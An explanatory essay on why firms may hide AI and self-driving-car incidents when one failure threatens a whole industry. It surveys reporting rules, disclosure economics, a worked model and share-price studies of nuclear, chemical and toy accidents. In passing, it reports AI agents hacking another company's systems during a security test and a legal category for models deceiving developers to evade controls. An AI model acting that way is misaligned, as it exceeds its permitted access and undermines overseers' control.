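# Incentives to conceal AI incidents when one event threatens an entire industry

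## How incident reporting works and why firms may hide incidents

Incident reporting means telling an authority about events in which a technology caused or could have caused harm. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done it for decades. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to require it of companies that make or run self-driving cars, and lawmakers in several places have since written similar requirements for developers of the most capable AI models. The company that must file the report is often the only party that knows what happened, and the report may hurt that company.

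A company that runs driverless taxis might record a collision that nobody outside the company saw in full. If it reports the collision truthfully, it could lose its operating permit. The report could also turn the public against driverless cars in general, which would hurt competitors that had nothing to do with the crash. If the company keeps quiet, perhaps nobody will find out. Does this risk to the whole industry make companies hide incidents, report them late or describe them incompletely?

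Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, because US law required their makers to report crashes before it required AI developers to report incidents. An automated driving system (ADS), which is Level 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering society SAE, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human must keep watching the road. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The think tank Brookings describes such models as large systems, trained on vast datasets, that people reuse across many applications. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on such models that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

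Definitions of "incident" vary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, apply the word to any event that caused harm or could have, which includes near misses, where harm was possible but did not occur. Statutes use narrower categories. The EU AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident", which mostly means harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event, three of which involve actual harm. The fourth, a model deceiving its own developer to get around its controls, can count before anyone is hurt if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Neither law defines "incident" on its own, as Sidhu,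 Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

### What the reports are for

A regulator can learn little from one crash, but several reports of the same kind of failure give it grounds to suspect a defect. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the agency's crash-reporting order, describes the reports as an early warning of safety defects and says that those on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations.

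Reports can also warn other firms. In the summer of 2026, a security evaluation at OpenAI went wrong and the company's models compromised another AI company's systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

Learning from incidents and punishing those responsible can conflict. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and concluded that systems built for both are rare, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer information. In US aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects voluntary reports and removes the names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. This is a form of safe harbor, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report promptly and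 truthfully. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway system modeled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so this protection alone does not seem to be enough to persuade companies to take part.

Much of what firms can learn from incidents comes from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Yet mandatory systems tend to leave near misses out. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add them to its order, saying they would increase the burden of reporting.

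### How a mandatory system runs

A mandatory reporting system must specify which events count, how quickly they must be reported, who receives the reports, how much the public sees, and what happens to those who don't comply. One example is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency issued in 2021 and has amended three times.

The reporting threshold is the level of harm or kind of event that makes a report compulsory. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on a public road if its system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For an automated driving system (ADS), the company must also report a crash after which a vehicle needs towing. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly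 report if they meet certain property-damage criteria. A high threshold exempts whole classes of event from reporting. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

Reporting deadlines run from the moment a company learns of an incident. NHTSA allows five days for serious crashes, starting when the company hears of the crash, even if only through an unverified allegation, a news story or a lawsuit. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's deadlines for serious incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

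Crash reports go to NHTSA, and reports under SB 53 normally go to California's Office of Emergency Services. NHTSA publishes its crash data every month, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the company's own account of the crash. A company that fails to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

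### Where reports fall short

Underreporting is any shortfall between what a rule requires companies to report and what they do report, whatever the cause. Concealment is deliberate underreporting, and it includes leaving a known fact out of a report that the company files. In practice the information goes missing in one of these ways:

- The company files nothing. It tows a damaged robotaxi to its depot, repairs it and never tells the agency.
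- The company files late. A report due in five days arrives after two months, when witnesses have forgotten the details.
- The company leaves out a decisive fact, as the robotaxi firm Cruise did when it reported a collision with a pedestrian but not that its car had then dragged her.
- The company claims confidentiality for the part that matters. The public can read the month and the severity of the crash, with a blank where the narrative should be.
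- The company classifies the event below the threshold. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the intruder had taken the encryption key as well, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.
- The company does not look. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of the samples in the training or test runs behind two incidents it reported in 2026, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study that applies criminology to AI incidents.

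A confidentiality claim is always deliberate because the company has to request it, though the reason may be a genuine trade secret. Unlike the other ways of withholding information, it isn't strictly underreporting, because the rule permits the request and NHTSA still reads the full text. But it keeps the information from the public and from other companies that might have learned something. Leaving out a decisive fact is deliberate if the company knew it, but not if nobody at the company had discovered it when the first report was filed.

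Everything else on the list can happen without any intent to conceal. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide to the data, warns that a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically may therefore learn of and report more crashes than a rival whose vehicles do not, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

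When the threshold for classifying an incident is vague, an honest misreading is hard to tell from evasion. Wei and Heim describe a period when NHTSA's demands for documents on safety defects were unclear. Carmakers under investigation denied that the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the same problems it had disputed.

Failure to look for incidents is the hardest to judge. A company can only report what it has detected, and even diligent companies miss things. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. But a company can also choose not to look. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear lawsuits may intentionally keep less documentation. If the duty to report begins only when a company learns of an incident, a company that avoids finding out may never break the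 rule.

### What a report can cost

Reporting an incident can obviously hurt the firm that reports it, since the report may lead to an investigation, a recall, a fine or the suspension of a permit, and may give evidence to people who want to sue. Fear of lawsuits seems to matter a good deal, at least among individuals. In a survey of healthcare providers, again from Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports from opposing lawyers.

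The sector-wide loss is what all firms in an industry suffer when one firm's incident turns regulators, customers or investors against the technology. Two events of 2026 show how it might arise. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government was working on new safety requirements for autonomous vehicles in response to mishaps on the road. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, amid alarm over AI systems that had gone rogue, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Such rules may well be good policy, but they impose costs even on companies whose own systems caused no incident. The firm that decides whether to report bears only its share of the loss and its rivals bear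 the rest, so they too have a reason to prefer that it stay silent.

The extra loss a company faces if a concealed incident comes to light weighs against both of these. The company is then penalized for the missing or false report on top of any losses from the incident itself, and the regulator has reason to doubt everything it filed before. A company that reports honestly never faces this extra loss.

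A firm's incentive to hide an incident depends on the chance that someone outside the firm will learn of it. A crash on a public street tends to leave witnesses, a police file and perhaps another driver with reason to complain. NHTSA goes through police reports, media reports and consumer complaints to check that companies are reporting what they should. An incident inside an AI developer's own servers may leave only logs, and *Deviant Machines* observes that the firm running the system controls the record, the labels and the timing of any disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes California's SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to disclose their evidence and public bodies check it. The report adds that California will still need to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches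 the government.

### What the evidence can reach

A company that successfully hides an incident leaves no public record of doing so. Criminologists call the crimes missing from official statistics the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* treats AI developers' undisclosed incidents the same way. A low number of reports may therefore mean that the systems are safe, that nobody is monitoring them, or that someone is concealing incidents. Proven cases of concealment are also a biased sample because they include only failed attempts, leaving out companies that hid incidents more skilfully or had fewer witnesses.

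Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the problem. Economic models can identify when a firm would benefit from staying silent, but not whether any firm stayed silent for that reason. Studies of share prices and sales test whether one firm's accident hurts its rivals. If it does not, sector-wide loss cannot be a motive for concealment. Legal texts establish what companies had to report. Enforcement cases can reveal what people inside a company knew and when, but only for companies that got caught. Experiments and reforms come closest to showing cause, because researchers can see whether reporting changes when one rule does. Nuclear power offers a long history of an industry whose members believed that an accident at one plant could threaten them all. The frontier AI incidents of 2026 provide the most direct evidence on AI developers, but much of it comes from the developers themselves.

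Researchers can estimate how many incidents companies fail to report by comparing company reports with a second source, such as police files or news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for half of the matched incidents, and the results suggest that disclosure caught up only where someone could hold the company to account for the harm. This method gives at best a minimum count of unreported incidents, because it cannot find those that appear in neither record. It also cannot establish why a report is missing.

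## What economic theory predicts about staying silent

Economists first concluded that a seller with bad news could not profit from silence, because customers would assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered the seller with the most to gain from misleading customers, a monopolist whose customers have never bought from him and never will again. He may stay silent or be vague, but he may not lie, and customers can check any statement afterwards for free. Suppose he sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If he says that a box contains at least six, customers infer that it contains exactly six, because with seven he could truthfully have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they infer that the box is empty, so his best option is to state the exact number.

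Suppose ten robotaxi operators each had a different number of serious incidents last year, from zero to nine, and each knows only its own number. If none of them publishes, customers assume an average of 4.5 each. The operator with no incidents gains by publishing, which raises the average for the other nine to 5. The operator with one incident then has even more reason to publish. This continues until only the operator with nine is silent, and customers can infer its number. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked in practice, a law against lying would make a legal duty to report unnecessary.

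In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modeled "games of persuasion", in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which facts to show a buyer or a regulator. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means treating anything withheld as very bad news, and the seller's best response is to disclose everything. But this result requires that the buyer can detect when something is missing, which is more likely after a crash on a public street than after an incident on an AI developer's own servers.

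### When there may have been nothing to report

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price, even when releasing it would not hurt the business. Managers sometimes have no news and can't prove that they have none. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent firm has no news or is withholding bad news, which lets firms with bad news stay silent without being identified. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends the argument and also predicts partial disclosure.

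A hypothetical example illustrates how much firms can hide this way. Suppose every AI developer has a true safety score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, but only half of the developers have run the tests that reveal it. Customers pay according to the score they expect. In equilibrium, every developer that knows its score is below about 41 stays silent. Customers think a silent developer is probably untested, and untested developers average 50, but it might also be hiding a bad score, and those that hide their scores average about 21. Weighted by likelihood, the expected score of a silent developer is about 41, so a developer with a score of 30 would lose by publishing it. If customers know that 90% of developers have run the tests, the cutoff falls to about 24. If all of them have, it falls to zero and every developer discloses its score, as in Grossman's result.

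Because some developers never look for incidents, a developer that has found some can stay silent without arousing as much suspicion. A rule requiring all developers to monitor for incidents would therefore make silence more suspicious, even if it did not require them to report any.

Penalties for withholding information can lead sellers to disclose less. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a sale in which the seller has a legal duty to disclose, an investigator may later catch a seller who withheld information, and that seller then owes damages in proportion to how much the buyer overpaid. Over a wide range of values, raising the damages reduces disclosure. Buyers know they may collect damages later, so they pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, and the higher price tempts more sellers to stay silent. The result holds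 only while the damages a seller can expect to pay, allowing for the chance of escaping detection, are smaller than the overpayment. It also requires that the damages go to the buyer. A fine paid to the government, like NHTSA's civil penalties, would not raise the price in this way.

### Penalties and the temptation not to look

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) approached the question from the regulator's side in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a fixed sanction, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. They will report if the fixed sanction is no greater than the larger one multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the fine for a hidden chemical spill is $1 million and the regulator catches one in five hidden spills, a firm will report a spill when the fine for reporting is $200,000 or less.

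A regulator that sets the fine for firms that report at $200,000 loses no deterrence, because a firm expects to pay that much either way. The regulator also saves the money it would have spent investigating firms that confess, and can concentrate on the rest. When Kaplow and Shavell allow for several kinds of harm, the best scheme most often inspects those who say they did nothing wrong and never inspects those who admit to the worst acts. If the authorities already know about the harm and are looking for the culprit, they should offer a large discount for confessing while they have little evidence and a small one once they have a lot.

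Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people may fail to report because the discount for reporting is too small, given the actual chance of getting caught. They thought such small discounts were common in practice. Some people underestimate the chance of getting caught, or don't realize that they have done anything reportable. Others know from their own circumstances that nobody is likely to find out, which may often be true of AI developers.

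Heavier penalties can also discourage a firm from finding out about its own incidents. Arlen raised this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), and Arlen and Kraakman developed it in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Under strict liability, a firm pays for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it was. Monitoring saves the firm money by preventing some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers wrongdoing it failed to prevent, which makes the firm more likely to have to pay for it.

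Suppose a company has ten violations a year, outsiders notice two of them, and the company pays $20 million in fines, or $10 million for each. A monitoring program cuts the violations to eight but leaves records from which the authorities learn of six, so the fines rise to $60 million. The company is safer, but it pays $40 million more in fines, plus the cost of the program. Doubling the fine per violation would double the increase in fines to $80 million.

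Arlen and Kraakman propose setting high penalties and reducing them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that did all three would still owe a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it has a reason to prevent the wrongdoing. They were mainly concerned with deliberate wrongdoing by employees, but they say the general analysis also applies, with some changes, to unintentional harm, which is closer to a software failure or a crash.

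### Reputation as shared property

None of these models includes the firm's competitors. An incident at one firm can hurt the others only if outsiders judge each firm partly by the record of the whole group. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) treats a group's reputation as the aggregate of its members' reputations and assumes that outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly. Customers who could see every firm's record clearly would have no reason to care about the group, and if they could see nothing of it, no firm would have a reason to protect the group's good name. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called this shared reputation a "reputation commons", which every firm in an industry uses and any of them can spoil.

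In an earlier working-paper version, Tirole (1993) described a case in which corruption becomes more profitable for a single period, everyone takes part, and the damage lasts. The participants have spoiled their records, so they have less to gain from honesty afterwards. Outsiders can't tell newcomers apart from them and distrust everyone, so the newcomers also gain little from honesty and become corrupt. The group stays corrupt long after the original offenders have left, and a single crackdown has no lasting effect. Tirole called this an example, not a general result. If it carries over to incident reporting, a firm gains least from honesty in an industry that the public already distrusts.

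### A worked illustration

A small model can combine the shared risk with Kaplow and Shavell's choice between reporting and hiding. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A firm knows it has had an incident and must decide whether to report it. All costs are in millions of dollars.

- R is what an honest report costs the firm itself, for example in fines and lost sales. Here it is 10.
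- F is the extra penalty if someone discovers that the firm hid the incident. Here it is 2.
- p is the chance of that discovery.
- L is what the firm loses if regulators or the public shut down the whole sector.
- q is the chance that an honest report leads to a shutdown.
- r is the chance that a discovered cover-up does.

An honest report costs the firm R + qL on average. Silence costs nothing if it works and R + F + rL if it fails, so its average cost is p(R + F + rL). The firm does better to report when

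p ≥ (R + qL) / (R + F + rL)

The right-hand side is the threshold that the probability of discovery must exceed for the firm to do better by reporting. With no shared risk (L = 0), the threshold is 10/12, or 0.83, which is Kaplow and Shavell's rule with a sanction of 10 for reporting and 12 for getting caught. The table shows what happens when the firm would also lose 1,000 in a shutdown.

| Case | Threshold | Penalty F that would lower it to 0.5 | Threshold if reporting costs the firm nothing (R waived) |
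|---|---|---|---|
| No shared risk (L = 0) | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| L = 1,000, q = 0.1, r = 0.1 | 0.98 | 110 | 0.89 |
| L = 1,000, q = 0.1, r = 0.12 | 0.83 | 90 | 0.76 |
| L = 1,000, q = 0.1, r = 0.3 | 0.35 | none needed | 0.32 |

When q and r are both 0.1, a discovered cover-up is no more likely than an honest report to shut down the sector. The risk of a shutdown then adds 100 to the cost of reporting and 100 to the cost of getting caught. The penalty of 2, which was the firm's only reason to be honest, is now tiny by comparison, so the threshold rises to 110/112, or 0.98. But if a discovered cover-up is three times as likely as an honest report to shut down the sector, the threshold falls to 110/312, or 0.35. The shared risk then favors honesty, even though the firm would lose no more in a shutdown than before.

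As L grows, R and F matter less, and the threshold approaches q/r. This limit is 1 when a cover-up is as bad for the sector as the accident, and one third when it is three times as bad. The break-even point with these numbers is r = 0.12, where the threshold is 0.83, the same as without shared risk. The shared risk therefore favors silence only if a cover-up does the sector slightly more harm than the accident or less, here under 20% more. In general, the shared risk raises the threshold when r/q is below (R + F)/R. With a penalty of 10 instead of 2, the break-even point would be r = 0.2. Shared risk therefore favors silence over a wider range of r when a firm faces heavier penalties for concealment, although such a firm also starts from a lower threshold.

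The shared risk can also make ordinary enforcement much weaker. Without it, a penalty of 10 is enough to make the firm report whenever its chance of being found out is at least 50%. With q = r = 0.1, the penalty must be 110 to have the same effect.

Shared risk weakens a safe harbor even more. Suppose the law waives the whole cost of reporting, while a firm caught hiding an incident still pays 12. With no shared risk, the threshold drops from 0.83 to zero, and the firm reports everything. With q = r = 0.1, it drops only from 0.98 to 0.89, because the firm mostly fears the shutdown and the regulator can't promise how the public will react.

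The same formula applies to a report that leaves out an awkward fact. R is then the cost of including that fact, and p is the chance that outsiders learn it some other way. A firm may be certain that everyone will hear about a crash but think it unlikely that anyone will find out what the car did in the ten seconds after it.

The extra harm a cover-up does to the sector, compared with an honest report, is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Sector-wide shutdowns are rare, and when one follows a cover-up, it is hard to say what the accident alone would have done. Managers deciding whether to report would have to guess, and two sensible managers could reach opposite conclusions.

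### What rivals want

A rival bears neither R nor F when another firm has an incident. If the rival gains no customers from the incident, it cares only about the chance of a shutdown, which is q if the other firm reports and p times r if it stays silent. The rival therefore prefers disclosure when p is greater than q/r and silence when p is smaller. The amount it would lose in a shutdown affects only how strong that preference is.

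If q and r are equal, rivals prefer silence unless discovery is certain. If r is three times q, they prefer disclosure once the chance of discovery exceeds one third.

The firm's threshold always lies between R/(R + F), its value with no shared risk, and q/r, the threshold its rivals would choose for it. The more the firm would lose in a shutdown, the closer its threshold is to q/r. A market leader with its whole business in one technology should therefore behave much as its rivals would like, but a small operator or a large conglomerate with a minor robotaxi project may not.

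With q = 0.1 and r = 0.3, a small operator that would lose only 50 in a shutdown prefers to report if the chance of discovery is above 15/27, or 0.56. If the chance is 0.45, the operator would rather stay silent, but its rivals want it to report. If r falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 15/17, or 0.88. With a 0.95 chance of discovery, the operator would then choose to report, but its rivals would rather it didn't. Peer pressure can therefore favor either reporting or silence, and an industry body that urges its members to be responsible could mean either one.

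Rivals' interests also change once a cover-up has begun. If a competitor learns that a firm has hidden an incident and exposes it, the chance of a shutdown is r. If the competitor says nothing, the chance is only p times r, because the secret might hold. Even a rival that originally wanted the firm to report now has a reason to keep the secret. Companies that want openness would need to commit to it before they know who will have the next incident, for instance by agreeing to inspections, as nuclear operators did. Arlen and Kraakman describe a similar problem inside a single company. Managers may promise to investigate and report misconduct, but employees may not believe them, because investigating and reporting are costly and come only after the misconduct.

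*Sustaining Group Reputation* describes a laboratory experiment and distinguishes two tools that groups, but not individuals, can use to protect a shared reputation: sharing information about members and punishing them. In the model, sharing information with a regulator raises p. Punishment by peers raises F if they punish a firm for concealing an incident, and R if they punish it for embarrassing them.

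One firm's openness may also affect what the others disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied several parties who each hold information that the same audience wants. They found that, under some conditions, disclosure by one party encourages the others to disclose if hiding information is costly, but discourages them if disclosing is costly. Penalties for concealment might therefore have a larger effect on an industry than on any one firm. Where reporting is costly, each firm may instead leave it to the others.

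### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that the firm can pay whatever it owes. Kaplow and Shavell suggest treating the offender's wealth as the upper limit on a sanction, and for a small firm that limit can be low. Leaving the shared risk aside, suppose the firm is worth 12. After paying 10 for the incident it has only 2 left to lose, so a fine of 110 works no better than a fine of 2, and the threshold stays at 0.83. If an honest report would bankrupt the firm by itself, no fine can make it report unless discovery is certain. Limited liability also caps L, since owners can't lose more than they have invested. A start-up with little capital will therefore give little weight to the ruin of its industry, whether that risk would otherwise encourage or discourage honesty.

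The calculation changes when a firm has many incidents. Suppose it has ten, each with a 20% chance of discovery, and that discovering one leads investigators to the rest. The chance that all ten stay hidden is only about 11%, which favors honesty, but the risks from reporting also add up. With L = 1,000, q = 0.1 and r = 0.3, if each report carries its own 10% risk of a shutdown, reporting all ten costs the firm about 751 on average, while hiding them all costs about 375. If the public gets used to the reports, so that the ten together carry only a 10% risk, reporting costs 200 and becomes the better choice. (Both figures for reporting include 100 for the direct cost of ten reports, and the figure for hiding assumes that a cover-up of ten incidents alarms the public no more than a cover-up of one.) Honesty may therefore cost firms less in an industry that discloses routinely from the beginning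 than in one whose first report comes as a shock.

A firm that has hidden one incident may fear that honestly reporting the next will lead investigators to the earlier one. Reporting then carries the added risk of a penalty for the old cover-up. Tirole's corrupt members similarly have less to gain from honesty once their records are spoiled, but here nobody else knows about the firm's record yet.

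In practice, a manager makes the decision that this section has so far attributed to the firm. Arlen and Kraakman assume that companies maximize profits, but acknowledge that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the cost of policing without directly bearing the company's liability. They add that a manager may have retired or changed jobs by the time misconduct is discovered. Suppose the chance of discovery is 0.5 and the firm should report whenever that chance is above 0.35. A manager who weighs the costs exactly as the firm does, but has an even chance of leaving before discovery, faces an effective chance of 0.25, which is below the threshold, and keeps quiet. Making managers personally liable, or paying employees who report wrongdoing, might correct this. Arlen and Kraakman treat such measures as additions to corporate liability, and would not redesign that liability to deal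 with disloyal managers.

When an incident leads customers to switch to a rival, both companies' incentives change. For the firm with the incident, lost sales are part of R. If they raise R from 10 to 30 while F stays at 2, the threshold with no shared risk rises from 0.83 to 0.94, so competition makes silence more attractive. The rival weighs the gain from new customers against the risk of a shutdown. Suppose q and r are both 0.1 and the rival would lose 1,000 in a shutdown. If no customers switch, it prefers silence. If it would gain customers worth more than 100 whenever the incident came out, it prefers disclosure and would even expose a cover-up itself. Sales and share prices can show whether another firm's accident brings a company customers or drives them away.

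## Whether one firm's accident harms its rivals

Share prices react to an accident within days, so economists often use them to estimate what it cost a company and its competitors. The usual method is an event study, which compares a share's return after the accident with the return investors would have expected from the market's movement alone. Suppose that in an earlier, quiet period a share moved by 0.8% whenever the market moved by 1%. On the day after a competitor's accident, the market rises by 1% and the share falls by 2.2%. The gap between the expected +0.8% and the actual −2.2% is an "abnormal return" of −3%. In symbols:

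abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

Here R is the share's return, M is the market's return, β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market (0.8) and α is its usual drift (zero in this example). Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days or weeks and average them across companies. They treat the result as the effect of the accident, which is valid only if the accident surprised investors and no other news about the company came out at the same time.

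One firm's accident can lower or raise a rival's share price. The price falls if investors expect the accident to bring stricter rules or frighten customers away from the whole industry (contagion). It rises if they expect customers to switch from the firm that had the accident to the rival (substitution). The share price reflects only the net effect. If investors expect new rules to reduce a rival's value by 2% and new customers to add 2%, its price does not change.

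A fall in share price also reflects both the size of a loss and its probability. Rivals' shares might drop by 1% because investors are sure of a 1% loss, or because they see a 1% chance of losing everything. In the previous section's model, an event study therefore estimates something closer to q × L (the chance of a shutdown times the loss it would cause) than to L itself.

### Utility shares after nuclear accidents

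On March 28, 1979, a reactor failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, noted that cancellations of planned plants, tighter safety rules and delays in certifying new reactors followed. The shares of the 83 electric utilities they examined lost an average of 4% over five weeks, according to the summary in Aktar (2005), *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*. Utilities that got at least 20% of their capacity from nuclear power lost 6.6%. Those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built Three Mile Island's, lost 6.9%. The two groups probably overlap, but the small difference suggests that investors worried more about nuclear power in general than about one builder's design.

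Hill and Schneeweis (1983) studied the monthly returns of 64 utilities, 34 with nuclear plants and 30 without. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy Stocks* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) reports that the nuclear utilities in their study had statistically significant losses in the month of the accident and the month after, while the other utilities' losses were not significant. All 64 companies sold electricity, so the losses seem to have spread mainly among companies that used the same technology.

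*An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983), by contrast, found no spillover. It followed 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for 60 weeks on either side of the accident, and the utilities' cumulative abnormal returns stayed around zero. Only those of the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, fell persistently, and even that result disappeared once the analysis allowed for a change in the risk of its shares. A version published in 1986, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, presents this as a challenge to Bowen and his co-authors, and warns that simply adding up abnormal returns can mislead.

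The findings may differ partly because the studies measured returns over windows of different lengths. After the accident, weekly returns on the nuclear portfolio that Chen and colleagues studied had a standard deviation of about 2.1%. Over 60 weeks, that adds up to random movement of around 16%, which could easily hide a loss of 6% or 7% in the first five weeks. A short window makes such a loss easier to detect but can't show whether it lasted.

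American utility shares fell after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, even though the reactors there had a different basic design from those in the United States. By Aktar's account, one earlier study found the largest losses among utilities that got less than 20% of their power from nuclear plants, which is hard to explain if investors were judging exposure to the technology. Aktar's own analysis of 99 utilities, however, found larger losses among companies with more nuclear capacity and those already in trouble with the nuclear regulator.

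After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, an international index of nuclear companies fell by 7.7% on the first trading day and 5.4% on the second, while an index of clean-energy companies rose by more than 4.5% on both days. Ferstl and colleagues then studied individual companies in four countries. Nuclear shares fell and alternative-energy shares rose in Japan, France and Germany, but the study could not confirm an effect in the United States. The accident therefore harmed rivals that used the same technology but helped those that used a different one. How much a company suffered probably depended on what investors expected its government to do. The German government, for example, announced within three days that it would reconsider nuclear power.

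### Chemical plants and airlines

A single disaster gives only one observation of how investors react. The best evidence on repeated accidents comes from *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), which studied the US chemical industry from 1980 to 2000. Barnett and King searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks and found 359 possible accidents. They kept the 92 that had injured or killed someone, could be dated and attributed to a company, and did not coincide with other company news. They then measured how the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations moved over the five days after each accident at another firm.

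The firms that had the accidents lost about 1% of their value on average, and a further 2.6% if an employee died. The effect on their rivals changed after December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989 it cost them about 1.1%, and after that the loss was negligible. Bhopal is not among the 92 accidents, so the higher figure reflects how investors reacted to much smaller accidents once they had a catastrophe in mind.

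The estimate for the early years is weak. Each of the study's 30,751 observations pairs a firm with an accident elsewhere, and only about 4% come from before Bhopal, probably covering no more than a handful of accidents. Share prices in one industry also tend to move together, so the data contain fewer independent tests than observations. The estimate of the later decline is based on many more accidents. Barnett and King also checked whether that decline simply reflected fading memories of Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain it.

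Their explanation is Responsible Care, a safety program that the industry's trade association introduced in response to Bhopal. Members gave thousands of plant tours, told local officials about their risks and coordinated their emergency response. Once the program existed, an accident at a member firm did less harm to the rest of the industry. But members were no better protected than nonmembers from accidents at other companies, so investors do not seem to have treated membership as a sign that a firm was safe.

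Earlier research had found that members did not cut their pollution faster than other firms. The program may therefore have reduced the sector-wide loss without making plants much safer. Neighbors and regulators who already knew about a plant's dangers may have learned less from an accident there, which would fit the idea that honest reports do less harm in an industry that discloses routinely. But the program also included millions of dollars of advertising and coordinated public relations, and the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of disclosure from that of publicity.

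Air travel is a useful contrast because the public hears about every major crash. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) estimated how much demand for an airline's flights differed from its expected level after an accident. It found little or no effect before the US government deregulated the industry in 1978, and only weak signs of an effect after later crashes. The airline's shares fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was small compared with the total cost of the crash to society.

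If passengers hardly avoid the airline that crashed, its rivals have few customers to gain. There is also little sign that rivals lose customers to a general fear of flying. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash. A visible and deadly airline accident therefore need not threaten the industry, at least when passengers have decades of experience with the technology.

### When customers avoid a whole group

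Sales data, unlike share prices, can show whether customers left the industry or just changed suppliers. In 2007, US regulators issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products, most of them because of lead. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) found large losses among manufacturers that had recalled nothing.

In their earlier working paper, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) used monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. At Christmas 2007, manufacturers without a recall sold about 25% less than two years before. That drop was nearly as large as the one for manufacturers with recalls, whose sales of the kinds of toy they had recalled fell by roughly 30%.

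Comparing sales across years can confuse the effect of the recalls with that of a weak economy, though video game sales rose strongly over the last of those years and book sales were flat. The losses also did not follow company lines, since a manufacturer that recalled one type of toy did not lose extra sales on its other types. Parents may not have known which brands belonged to which manufacturer, or they may have thought that a problem with painted trains gave little reason to worry about plastic toys.

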